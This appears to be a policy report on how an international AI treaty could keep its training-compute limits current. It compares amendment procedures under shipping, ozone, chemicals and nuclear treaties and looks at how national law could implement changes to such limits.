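# Designing an international AI treaty: technical annexes, working groups and compatible national laws

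## How treaties change and how they become national law

An international AI treaty would be an agreement between states, binding under international law, to limit or supervise the development of artificial intelligence. It would need lasting promises, such as a promise to admit inspectors, and technical rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train a single model. The technical rules would become outdated much faster than the promises. A limit that looked cautious when diplomats agreed on it could allow dangerous models by the time enough parliaments had approved a lower one. Because a treaty binds states and the people who train models work mostly for companies, each change also has to be written into national law before any company must obey it.

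Drafters of older treaties on shipping, ozone, chemicals and nuclear material faced the same difficulty. Their solutions differ in who may change a technical rule, by what vote, how quickly, and who can refuse the change.

### Why a limit on training goes out of date

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOPS, with a final S, is the number of operations a chip or cluster performs each second.) A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Proposals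 for an international agreement would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

Regulators count compute because they can measure it, whereas nobody can measure in advance how dangerous a finished model will be. But compute becomes a less reliable guide to danger every year because, as Epoch AI explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better model designs and better-filtered training data reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of this reduction from threefold to sixtyfold a year. In an example of the low figure from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic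 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett's employer. It is an average with subjective weights, and the median of the same data is about sixteenfold.

Slow procedures for changing a limit would fall behind even at the low rate. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a limit L has to fall to L/gᵗ after t years to keep out equally capable models. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years at the threefold rate, and to about 4 × 10²² at the sixteenfold rate. Other rules have to change too. As Barnett points out, models that need less compute also fit on smaller clusters of chips, so inspectors would have to watch smaller sites.

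Sometimes changing the number in a threshold will not be enough. Existing thresholds count only training, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of them attaches a duty to inference, the computing a finished model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers can now make a model more capable without extra training by letting it run longer on a problem. If a treaty allowed its experts to adjust figures but not to add a new kind of measurement, they could not respond quickly to this change.

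### From signature to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the law about treaties themselves. Negotiators first adopt a text, by the consent of all the states that drew it up or, at an international conference, by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting. A state that then signs is usually obliged only not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the later act by which the state binds itself. The treaty enters into force on the terms it sets or, if it sets none, once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. A state is a party once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it.

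According to the *Treaty Handbook*, the United Nations' guide for officials, the gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary legislation. There is generally no deadline for ratification. In *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a table of fifty treaties by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, the 21 that do not mainly concern intellectual property took a median of 1.86 years from agreement to entry into force, and a mean of 3.42. Such a sample understates delays because treaties that never enter into force have no waiting time to record. Even the median wait would leave a compute limit nearly eight times too high at the threefold annual rate.

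Disarmament treaties are a closer comparison for an AI treaty than copyright treaties. *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (2024), which covers 1976 to 2020, found that states join more slowly when a treaty imposes strong obligations and when they have rivalries with other states. They join faster when the treaty is precise and delegates authority. A detailed annex and an expert body might therefore not slow ratification of an AI treaty, but heavy obligations and the rivalry between the United States and China probably would.

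Drafters can avoid some of the waiting by keeping basic duties and institutions in the main articles and putting lists, limits or procedures in a technical annex. The annex is as binding as the rest of the treaty, but the treaty may allow it to be changed by a quicker procedure than full amendment. Under one such procedure, tacit acceptance, which shipping conventions rely on, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. States can also start with a framework convention, which sets general duties and a standing conference and leaves specific commitments to later agreements. They did this with the 1992 climate convention, and set emission targets later in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. This approach makes the first agreement easier to reach but does little to speed up later ones, because a protocol is a treaty in its own right and each state has to ratify it separately.

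Governments can also skip ratification by making a political commitment, for instance in a summit declaration. They can then revise it whenever they like, and no state has a legal claim against another that ignores it. According to the *Treaty Handbook*, an exchange of letters or a memorandum of understanding can be a treaty despite its title if the parties clearly intend legal obligations, "as opposed to mere political commitments".

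### The default rules for amendment

Where a treaty has no rules on amendment, Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention apply. Every state that has consented to the treaty must be notified of a proposed amendment and may take part in deciding how to respond. An amendment is a new agreement and goes through adoption, consent and entry into force, as the original did. It binds only the parties that accept it, and the old text still applies between them and the parties that do not. A state that joins after the amendment enters into force normally becomes a party to the amended treaty, and to the unamended treaty in its dealings with parties that have not accepted the amendment. A smaller group of parties may also change the treaty among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it and the change does not harm the other parties' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose.

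Suppose five states have agreed on a training ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, and four of them later agree to lower it to 10²⁴. Under these rules, the four must observe the lower ceiling toward one another. The fifth may still train up to 10²⁵, and the others have no grounds under the treaty to object.

Amending a treaty through its own amendment clause can also be slow. In July 2005 states adopted an amendment that extended the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material to cover nuclear facilities and sabotage. It entered into force nearly 11 years later, on 8 May 2016, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. Two thirds of the parties had to accept it first, and World Nuclear News reported in *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016) that Nicaragua provided the decisive 102nd acceptance.

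The 102 acceptances were two thirds of the 152 parties that the convention had in 2016. New members can therefore increase the number of acceptances an amendment needs while it is pending. The UN Secretary-General, who is the depositary for many treaties, also includes states that joined after the vote when a clause requires a proportion of the parties. Nobody knows whether training efficiency will keep improving threefold a year for a decade, but if it did, a compute limit that took as long to enter into force as the nuclear amendment would be about 150,000 times too high by then.

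### How environmental treaties handle it

The fullest count of amendment rules is a survey in the *Leiden Journal of International Law* of 691 environmental treaties, signed between 1857 and 2015, each among three or more states. Of these, 335 have amendment provisions. Treaties with explicit amendment procedures average 1.42 amendments, compared with 0.10 for treaties without them. The provisions may not explain the whole difference. States presumably include them when they expect to need them, and treaties that have them also tend to have more parties, which makes renegotiating from scratch harder.

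Many treaties have one procedure for changing the main text and another for changing the annexes, so the 335 treaties contain 491 procedures. The survey groups these procedures into four families by three features: the vote that adopts a change, the acceptances that bring it into force, and the states it then binds.

Under a *hard veto*, a change takes effect only when every party has agreed to it, and it then applies to all of them. A 2013 agreement on oil pollution in the Arctic uses this rule. Under a *soft veto*, every party must still agree to adopt a change, but a party can then stay out by not ratifying it. The treaty on plant genetic resources requires consensus to adopt a change, which takes effect among the members that ratify it once two thirds have done so. A *soft majority* removes the veto on adoption but keeps the right to stay out. In the climate convention, three quarters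 of the parties can adopt an amendment if consensus fails, and it binds those that accept it. A *hard majority* removes both the veto and the right to stay out. A state in the minority must accept the change or leave the treaty, or in a few treaties is bound by the new rule without having agreed to it. The 2006 tropical timber agreement requires states to accept or leave, and gives those that have not yet accepted ninety days to do so.

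| Family | Can one state block adoption or entry into force for all? | Can a party stay in the treaty without the change? | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Yes | No, the change binds all or none | 33.8% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | Yes, at adoption | Yes | 20.4% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | No | Yes | 39.3% | 2.75 | 38 |
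| Hard majority | No | No | 6.1% | 1.40 | 30 |

The two veto families together make up 54.2 per cent of the procedures, so most procedures still let any single state stop a change. The survey found no move away from vetoes over the decades. The rules for changing annexes are looser, and 53 per cent of the procedures written specially for them are soft majorities. But even a soft majority lets each state decide whether to be bound. Only 16 of the 491 procedures could bind a party that neither agreed nor left. Most of these cover minor matters, and the few consequential ones have never been used.

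A soft majority, in which an amendment binds only the states that accept it, fragments a treaty, and the fragmentation grows quickly as more states stay outside. A treaty among six states consists, in effect, of 15 two-way relationships. If one state stays outside an amendment, the old rule still governs 5 of them. If two stay outside, it governs 9, although four of the six states have accepted the new rule.

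### What changes when the subject is security

These figures are a poor guide to an AI agreement in several respects. The survey counts a treaty's amendments, not how long each one took. It also leaves out treaties between two states, which may include the nearest precedent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) identifies that precedent as the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which combined detailed technical rules with elaborate verification. The treaty lasted fifteen years, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Majority voting cannot work between two parties, and if one of them uses an opt-out, the right to refuse a change that binds the others, the old terms stay in force.

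A holdout could also weaken an AI treaty more than a pesticide ban. The ban still prevents most of the harm in other countries when one country keeps using the pesticide, but if one of two rivals keeps the right to train larger models, the other may see no reason to restrain itself.

The limited evidence suggests that powerful states know this. In the survey, treaties that include the United States or Russia tend to have a hard veto. Treaties that include China tend to have soft majorities, though partly because China has joined fewer treaties, and larger ones. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the survey counts as environmental, lets a majority bind the other parties to an amendment but gives each of the original parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, a veto.

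The commentary to a draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that states have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. They rely on a review conference every five years for the first, and negotiated new treaties when new problems came up under the second. Neither method suits a number that must be lowered every year. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the commentary also cites, is a more useful example because it has an easier process for administrative and technical changes.

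### From the treaty to the company

A new limit may be in force between states without binding any company. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a party cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. So if a parliament is late in passing the law that applies the limit to companies, the state is in breach even though its companies can still lawfully train models that exceed it.

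How much a parliament must do to bring a treaty into national law depends on the country's constitution. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. In France and the Netherlands, courts can apply a ratified and published treaty directly. This difference matters less for a ban on training, because somebody must still create the offence, set the penalties and give an agency the power to inspect data centres. Nearly every country would therefore need an implementing law, which makes the treaty's duties binding on companies and people.

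The United States can join an international agreement in three ways. The president can submit it to the Senate as a treaty, which needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The president can instead seek a simple majority in both houses of Congress, which makes it a congressional-executive agreement, or, within narrower limits, act on presidential authority alone. All three can bind the country internationally. In 1972 President Nixon used two of them for agreements with the Soviet Union, sending the treaty on missile defences to the Senate and the interim agreement on offensive missiles to both houses. A 1961 statute bars the president from acting alone on an agreement that would limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Whether a ceiling on commercial AI training would count is an open question. The two-house route is practical for an AI agreement because one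 bill can both approve the agreement and contain the implementing law.

That law also has to accommodate a training limit that will change. The simplest approach is to copy the limit into the statute, but then the legislature must vote on every change. It can instead let a regulator update the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act does this by allowing the European Commission to revise its threshold without full parliamentary approval. The regulator may still act late or decide against the change. The fastest method is dynamic reference, in which the statute forbids training above the limit in the treaty's annex "as amended from time to time", so national law follows the annex without a further vote.

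The objection to dynamic reference is that it lets foreign governments help write a country's criminal law, and changes can take effect so quickly that a company could find that a training run it planned lawfully has become an offence. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce decisions that the parties to the ozone treaty had taken after the United States ratified it, partly because treating them as law would raise constitutional doubts about handing legislative power to an international body. Drafters can reduce the problem with a notice period or a window in which the legislature may reject a change. They also have to refer to the annex as it binds their own country. Otherwise a government could opt out of a new limit under the treaty and find its companies still subject to it under national law.

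## Shipping conventions: technical rules that take effect unless states object

In the 1960s, ships were changing faster than governments could approve new standards for them, so treaty rules became outdated. Shipping regulators responded with tacit acceptance, which counts a state's silence as agreement and has been in use for about fifty years.

### Why explicit acceptance failed

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is responsible for more than 50 treaties and agreements. The main one on safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets minimum standards for building, equipping and operating ships. The 1960 version, reproduced in the maritime law database i-law, could be amended either by unanimous agreement or by two-thirds votes in both IMO's Maritime Safety Committee and its Assembly, followed by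 acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

Governments adopted six sets of amendments this way between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to how the agency's treaties work. The guide attributes this to the two-thirds requirement, which usually made a treaty harder to amend than to bring into force. The current version of SOLAS, for example, needed only 25 states to enter into force, provided that they had half the world's merchant tonnage. It now has at least 167 parties, so a two-thirds requirement would now mean at least 112 acceptances. Even governments that had no objection to an amendment had to process it and send in a formal acceptance.

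Governments eventually wrote a new convention, SOLAS 1974, which incorporated all six sets of amendments. It entered into force in May 1980, so the changes agreed in 1966 took about 14 years to become binding. Other amendments never became binding, such as the October 1971 amendments on ships' tanks to the 1954 convention on oil pollution, which i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* still lists as not in force.

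Adding a faster procedure to an existing treaty can fail for the same reason. In 1975 IMO's Assembly adopted a new article on amendment procedure for the convention on load lines, which limits how heavily ships may be loaded. i-law's *1975 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* lists that article as not in force either. Drafters of an AI treaty would do well to include a fast procedure from the start, because adding it later would require using the slow one.

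### How a change to SOLAS takes effect

SOLAS 1974 kept explicit acceptance for amendments to its main articles and to the first chapter of its annex, which contains general provisions. Tacit acceptance applies to amendments to the remaining chapters, which contain the technical standards. Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as amended*, sets out the steps.

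A party sends its proposal to IMO's Secretary-General, who circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. One of the committee's expert sub-committees usually works out the technical text. The committee then meets in "expanded" form, so that SOLAS parties that are not IMO members can take part. At least a third of all parties must be present, and two thirds of those present and voting must support the change.

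The Secretary-General then notifies every party and the objection period begins. It lasts two years unless the committee, again by a two-thirds vote, sets a different period of at least one year. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage. Otherwise it counts as accepted when the period ends, and six months later it enters into force for every party that has not objected. This is what the survey of environmental treaties calls a soft majority, but a state has to act to stay out.

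With 167 parties, the old rule would require 112 governments to act before a change could take effect, while under tacit acceptance 56 must object to stop it. Fifty-six parties are also enough to hold a vote, and if all of them voted, 38 could adopt a change. The tonnage test protects countries with large fleets from being outvoted by countries with few ships. An AI treaty could use shares of the world's AI computing in the same way, although the United States might then be able to block any change alone.

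The other major convention that uses the procedure is MARPOL, the 1973 treaty on pollution from ships. Changes to its annexes can enter into force 16 months after adoption, compared with a minimum of 18 months under SOLAS. Under i-law's *Convention on Facilitation of International Maritime Traffic, 1965, as amended*, which covers port paperwork, a change to the annex takes effect 15 months after governments receive it, unless a third of them refuse it within the first 12 months.

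According to IMO, amendments usually take 18 to 24 months to enter into force. That is fast for a treaty but slow for AI. By the time a new compute limit took effect, it would be five to nine times too high at the threefold annual rate of efficiency gains, and 64 to 256 times too high at the sixteenfold rate. Drafters could reduce the gap by adopting a schedule of falling limits in a single vote, but they would have to guess the rate of improvement in advance.

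### A new chapter for offshore workers

In November 2022 the committee adopted a SOLAS chapter on ships that carry workers to offshore wind farms, oil platforms and similar sites. The convention had no category for these people. The resolution, printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026), fixed all the dates in advance:

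| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The committee adopts the chapter | 10 November 2022 |
| The chapter counts as accepted unless enough parties have objected | 1 January 2024 |
| The chapter enters into force | 1 July 2024 |

The process took just under 20 months from the vote. Shipowners knew from the first day when the rules would probably start. Existing ships already permitted to carry such workers had until a scheduled survey after that date to comply. The British government presented the printed text to Parliament in April 2026, 21 months after the chapter took effect.

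Most of the detailed requirements are in a separate code, which the chapter makes binding "as may be amended", provided that the amendments go through the same tacit procedure. This dynamic reference lets the committee update the code without reopening the chapter.

Preparation came before the 20 months. IMO had issued interim recommendations on carrying such workers in 2016, so the industry had years of experience with voluntary standards before the binding ones. IMO is following the same sequence for AI-enabled and remotely operated ships. Marine Link (2026) reported that the committee adopted a code for them in May 2026 and plans binding rules later.

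### The record since 1974

The survey of environmental treaties counts 58 amendments to SOLAS 1974 and 115 to its codes and other mandatory instruments. IMO's register of treaty actions, which runs to October 2021, lists 181 sets of amendments for the convention and codes together (IMO 2021).

Objections are rare. The register covers 19 sets of changes adopted between April 1988 and May 1995, and only four drew an objection, one each. Romania, Britain and Finland were among the objectors, and no objection came close to blocking a change.

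The procedure can still be slow if states make a change depend on a slower process. In 1990 the committee adopted changes to the codes for chemical and gas tankers, but made them conditional on the entry into force of two 1988 protocols that states had to ratify. The protocols did not meet their conditions for entry into force until February 1999, and the code changes took effect a year later, nearly ten years after the committee adopted them. A compute limit that depended on a separate agreement about inspections could be delayed in the same way.

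### How national law keeps up

Tacit acceptance would save little time if a legislature had to approve every change. An American statute on another IMO treaty, the Convention for Safe Containers, avoids this by treating the articles and the annexes differently. Under OpenJurist's *46 USC Appendix 1507* (the old US Code numbering), the president needs the Senate's advice and consent to accept a change to the convention itself. For a change to an annex, the secretary of state decides whether to accept or object, with the agreement of a second cabinet secretary but no role for the Senate.

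Congress thus gave the executive power over future annex changes before knowing what they would be. The statute determines only who responds to those changes on behalf of the United States. An agency will usually still have to write a new standard into its regulations before companies must follow it. Congress could pass a similar clause for an AI treaty, but it might hesitate to delegate a decision that could stop the largest US companies from training their next models.

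When a legislature has to act, a government can object to gain time. In July 1999 Finland objected to the changes for chemical and gas tankers because they partly conflicted with Finnish law. It told IMO it would accept them once it had changed the law. It withdrew the objection that December, and the changes took effect for Finland in February 2000, on the same day as for everyone else.

### Whether silence is consent

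Treaty law rests on consent, but a government may be silent because it agrees or because nobody there has read the proposal. Abashidze (2025), in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, reports the criticism that states with small administrations carry a disproportionate burden, because they have to follow every amendment and object in time. If they miss one, they may be bound by a rule that harms them. IMO's register lists 181 sets of amendments for one treaty, more than four a year.

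Defenders reply that states consented to the procedure when they joined, and that each can refuse a change by objecting in writing. A Polish law article, *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*, points out that the deadline for objecting falls before the change enters into force, so an objecting state is not abandoning a duty it already had. Abashidze accepts the criticism but considers the procedure a pragmatic balance between sovereignty and effective decisions.

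Under Article VIII, however, parties that have accepted a change need not recognise the certificates of an objecting state's ships on the matters the change covers, which could cause those ships trouble in foreign ports. France considered this rule contrary to international law and said it would not recognise its use against French ships. A state that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if the committee allows, and the others must go on recognising its certificates. Panama did this in 1996 because some of the organisations it had authorised to act for it needed longer to show that they met new requirements.

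The low number of objections does not show that most governments approved the changes, because the register does not distinguish governments that approved a change from those that overlooked it. The opt-out protects states that have the staff to notice a problem. An AI treaty would probably need to do more for the others, because few governments employ people who can judge what a new compute limit would allow. Its technical body could send every party a plain assessment of each proposed change well before the deadline for objections.

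Some governments have also wanted to limit which rules states can change this way. In comments collected by the United Nations, one government argued that simplified consent should be the exception and apply only to technical annexes of framework treaties. The Netherlands was more favourable, and expected the acceptability of treaties to depend increasingly on how well states could adapt them.

### The dispute over a carbon price

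IMO is now struggling to use tacit acceptance for a measure much more costly than a safety standard. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a draft addition to MARPOL, the Net-Zero Framework, which would charge ships that exceeded emission limits. The vote was 63 to 16, according to Professional Mariner's *IMO delays adoption of Net-Zero Framework for one year*. The committee planned to adopt the rules in October, and they would then have entered into force by tacit acceptance in late 2027.

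Before the October meeting, the Trump administration threatened tariffs and sanctions. At the meeting, opponents found support for a proposal to require explicit rather than tacit acceptance. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping association BIMCO, explains that the draft set fixed dates that began as soon as the 16-month tacit acceptance period would have ended. Under explicit acceptance, the rules would probably have taken effect much later, if at all, and some of those dates might already have passed.

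Delegates never voted on the choice because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. China and India had supported the framework in April but voted for the delay, and Japan and South Korea abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*.

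The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not put the framework to a vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations were by then arguing that mandatory payments did not belong in MARPOL's air pollution annex. Members instead approved an outline for a replacement, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker. The new rules would enter into force in 2029. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing one could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

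Opponents of an expensive rule have good reason to fight it before adoption, because blocking it afterwards would take objections from a third of the parties or from parties with half the tonnage. Tacit acceptance brings a rule into force sooner after the vote but doesn't make the vote easier to win. A lower compute limit would be more like the carbon price than a lifeboat standard, because it could cost companies billions of dollars and affect rival countries unequally. Drafters could at least avoid a dispute over scope by stating in the main articles that the annex may set and lower training limits.

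### What shipping has that AI lacks

Ships visit foreign ports, where local officials can check their certificates. If an officer has clear grounds to believe that a ship's condition does not match its papers, SOLAS allows the officer to keep it in port until it can sail safely. These checks matter a great deal because IMO has no enforcement powers of its own. If a state ignores a new standard, its ships may be detained abroad, and its shipowners can hardly avoid ports that apply the rules, since SOLAS covers about 99 per cent of world tonnage, according to Abashidze. Data centres, by contrast, stay in one country, and foreign inspectors need the host government's permission to enter them. Other countries could refuse to sell chips to a state that rejected a new limit, or ban models trained above it, but neither measure would necessarily stop the training.

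Shipping companies also want common rules. Their ships trade between many countries, and a separate standard in each would cost them more than a single strict one. BIMCO defends tacit acceptance, even after the carbon dispute, because it lets the industry know when new rules will apply. AI developers would also get some benefit from common rules, but a limit on training would restrict what they compete on, and governments regard the leading models as strategic assets.

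A new shipping rule often imposes its costs gradually. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, changes to ships' structure apply only to vessels whose construction begins after the change takes effect. Lowering a compute limit would achieve little if existing data centres were similarly exempt, because developers could keep using them to train models above the new limit.

Inspectors can also examine a ship's hull, engines and lifeboats without learning much that its owner needs to hide. Inspectors of an AI training run may need information about chips, code and model design that companies hide from competitors and governments from rival states. A state might therefore accept a limit but object to a new inspection method for fear of espionage.

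## The ozone and toxic chemicals treaties: binding adjustments compared with opt-outs

Under the shipping conventions, a state can opt out of a new technical rule by objecting to it. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave up that right only for decisions to tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the protocol's lists. Such a decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. The parties to the 2001 Stockholm Convention, which bans or restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, kept the right to refuse additions to its lists of chemicals, and some have accepted few or none.

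### A timetable that tightened by default

In March 1985, states adopted a framework convention, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. They agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

The Montreal Protocol's main limits covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The original text, reproduced in *Article 2* from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required each party to freeze its CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The last cut would apply unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of all parties' consumption, decided otherwise, so a deadlock would have left the stricter limit in place.

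An AI treaty could include a schedule of falling compute limits on the same terms. Parliaments would approve the whole schedule when they ratified the treaty, and a state that wanted to stop a later step would have to win the required large majority.

### Adjustments and amendments

Article 2(9) lets the parties go beyond the original schedule through an "adjustment". The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must base their decision on expert assessments and try to reach consensus. If they could not agree, the 1987 text allowed two thirds of the parties present and voting to adopt the adjustment "as a last resort", provided they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. Adjustments are "binding on all Parties" and take effect six months after the depositary notifies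 governments, unless the parties choose another date. A government that disagrees cannot opt out, and can legally avoid the adjustment only by leaving the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol capped each developed country's consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less harmful substitute for CFCs, at its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption. One adjustment in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* changed only that percentage, lowering it to 2.8. The parties adopted it on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The first adjustments, adopted in London on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

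Both took about eight months from the vote, less than half the minimum under SOLAS. In eight months, a compute limit would become about twice as high as it should be if efficiency triples each year, and about six times as high if efficiency grows sixteenfold each year. Counting the six months' notice before the meeting, it would be nearly four times or about 25 times as high as it should be.

Article 2(9) also lets the parties adjust the weights that convert tonnes of different chemicals into a common unit of ozone damage, so they can correct their method of measurement as quickly as they can lower a limit. An AI annex could include similar weights for computing operations, for instance based on their numerical precision. Its parties could then update the weights quickly if developers found a way to train models on operations that the old formula undercounted.

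Adding a chemical to the lists requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1987 text was ambiguous because it referred to the framework convention's amendment procedure but also made additions effective on a two-thirds vote. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* shows that the parties deleted the second provision when they added more CFCs and two solvents. Treating new chemicals differently from tighter limits makes political sense, because a government that has accepted limits on CFCs can expect tighter ones, whereas a new chemical may affect an industry it never agreed to regulate. Drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide in advance whether a limit on inference, for example, counts as a tighter version of the training limit or as a new subject.

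The London Amendment also penalizes states that refuse controls by restricting their trade. A state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. The other parties must stop importing the chemical from that state and exporting it there, unless they find that the state is complying anyway. A ban on chip exports, the nearest equivalent for AI, would have little effect on a state that made its own advanced chips.

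### Who can outvote whom

Adjustments originally needed support from parties that accounted for at least half of all consumption, which protected the largest users of CFCs. Three years later, the London Amendment replaced this rule with two majorities, one among developing countries and one among the other parties, so either group can now block an adjustment. Developing countries also received a fund to cover their extra costs and a ten-year delay in complying with the controls. If an AI treaty began with votes weighted by computing power, states with little of it would probably demand a similar change as a condition of joining.

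These adjustments qualify the finding, in the survey of environmental treaties, that the few consequential procedures for binding unwilling states had never been used. The survey presumably counted only amendments, which are formally distinct from adjustments. But in practice the parties have relied on consensus for adjustments. The possibility of a vote may make governments readier to compromise, but nobody knows whether a large producer would obey an adjustment it had voted against.

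### How experts prepare the decisions

The parties must review the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. An open-ended working group, which every party may attend, meets between the annual meetings to discuss the reports and negotiate draft decisions. Neither the panels nor the working group can bind a state. They contribute mainly by settling technical questions, such as whether a substitute exists, before governments bargain over what to require.

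The procedure for exemptions is slower than the one for limits. In 1997 the parties adjusted the protocol so that developed countries would have to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil, by 2005. They allowed exceptions for uses that they agreed were "critical". The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) traces how the United States obtained its exemptions for 2005:

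| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2002 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invites applications from users |
| February 2003 | The United States requests about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses |
| November 2003 | The parties consider the recommendations of two expert bodies and deadlock |
| March 2004 | An extraordinary meeting allows 8,942 tonnes |
| December 2004 | EPA issues the American rule |

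The process took 31 months. Developers would probably ask for exemptions from an AI limit too, perhaps for medical or scientific models. If each request had to pass through a national agency, a panel and a full conference, many would be out of date before the parties ruled on them.

### National bans on CFC spray cans

Some countries restricted CFCs before there was a treaty. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada introduced similar bans around the same time. The European Community took milder measures, capping production capacity and reducing the use of CFCs in spray cans by 30 per cent. The preamble of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* refers to precautionary measures already taken "at national and regional levels".

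The bans probably helped by showing that manufacturers could replace CFCs in a major use at a tolerable cost, and by giving several governments a reason to want the same rules abroad. American producers dropped their opposition to international limits in 1986, probably because they expected stricter American rules anyway and wanted foreign competitors to face similar ones.

But the bans may also have delayed agreement. In the talks before 1985, the countries with bans wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, and the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side was promoting the policy it already had. They could not agree, so the 1985 convention contained no limits. Incompatible national AI laws could cause a similar deadlock.

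Scientific evidence is a competing explanation for the protocol. According to a United Nations handbook (2018), discoveries about the ozone layer, including the damage above Antarctica, prompted governments to act. Scientists published the Antarctic finding in May 1985, two months after the framework convention, so it can help explain the protocol but not the convention. With only one such treaty to study, nobody can separate the bans' effect from the discovery's.

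The 1986 baseline also discouraged early cuts. A country that had already removed CFCs from its spray cans had to make the same percentage cuts as everyone else, but from a lower starting point and after it had already made the easiest ones. If governments expect an AI treaty to set limits relative to current computing use, they have a reason to build more data centres before it is signed. An absolute limit on each training run would avoid this incentive. The protocol does allow parties to adopt stricter measures than it requires, so a treaty need not hold back countries that want to move first.

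### Refusing a chemical under the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention, which initially covered 12 chemicals, now has 186 parties. The United States signed it in 2001 but has not ratified it. Any party can propose adding a chemical. A review committee of government-appointed experts first checks whether the chemical persists, accumulates in living things, travels long distances and is toxic. It then prepares a risk profile and, if it finds that global action is warranted, examines possible controls and their social and economic effects. In 2025 the committee had three more chemicals ready for the conference of the parties, according to IPEN (2025), a network of campaign groups.

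The committee only recommends listings, and the conference decides on them by consensus or, if that fails, by a three-quarters vote. A new listing takes effect one year after the depositary notifies governments, except for parties that have said they cannot accept it. Those parties may withdraw their refusal at any time.

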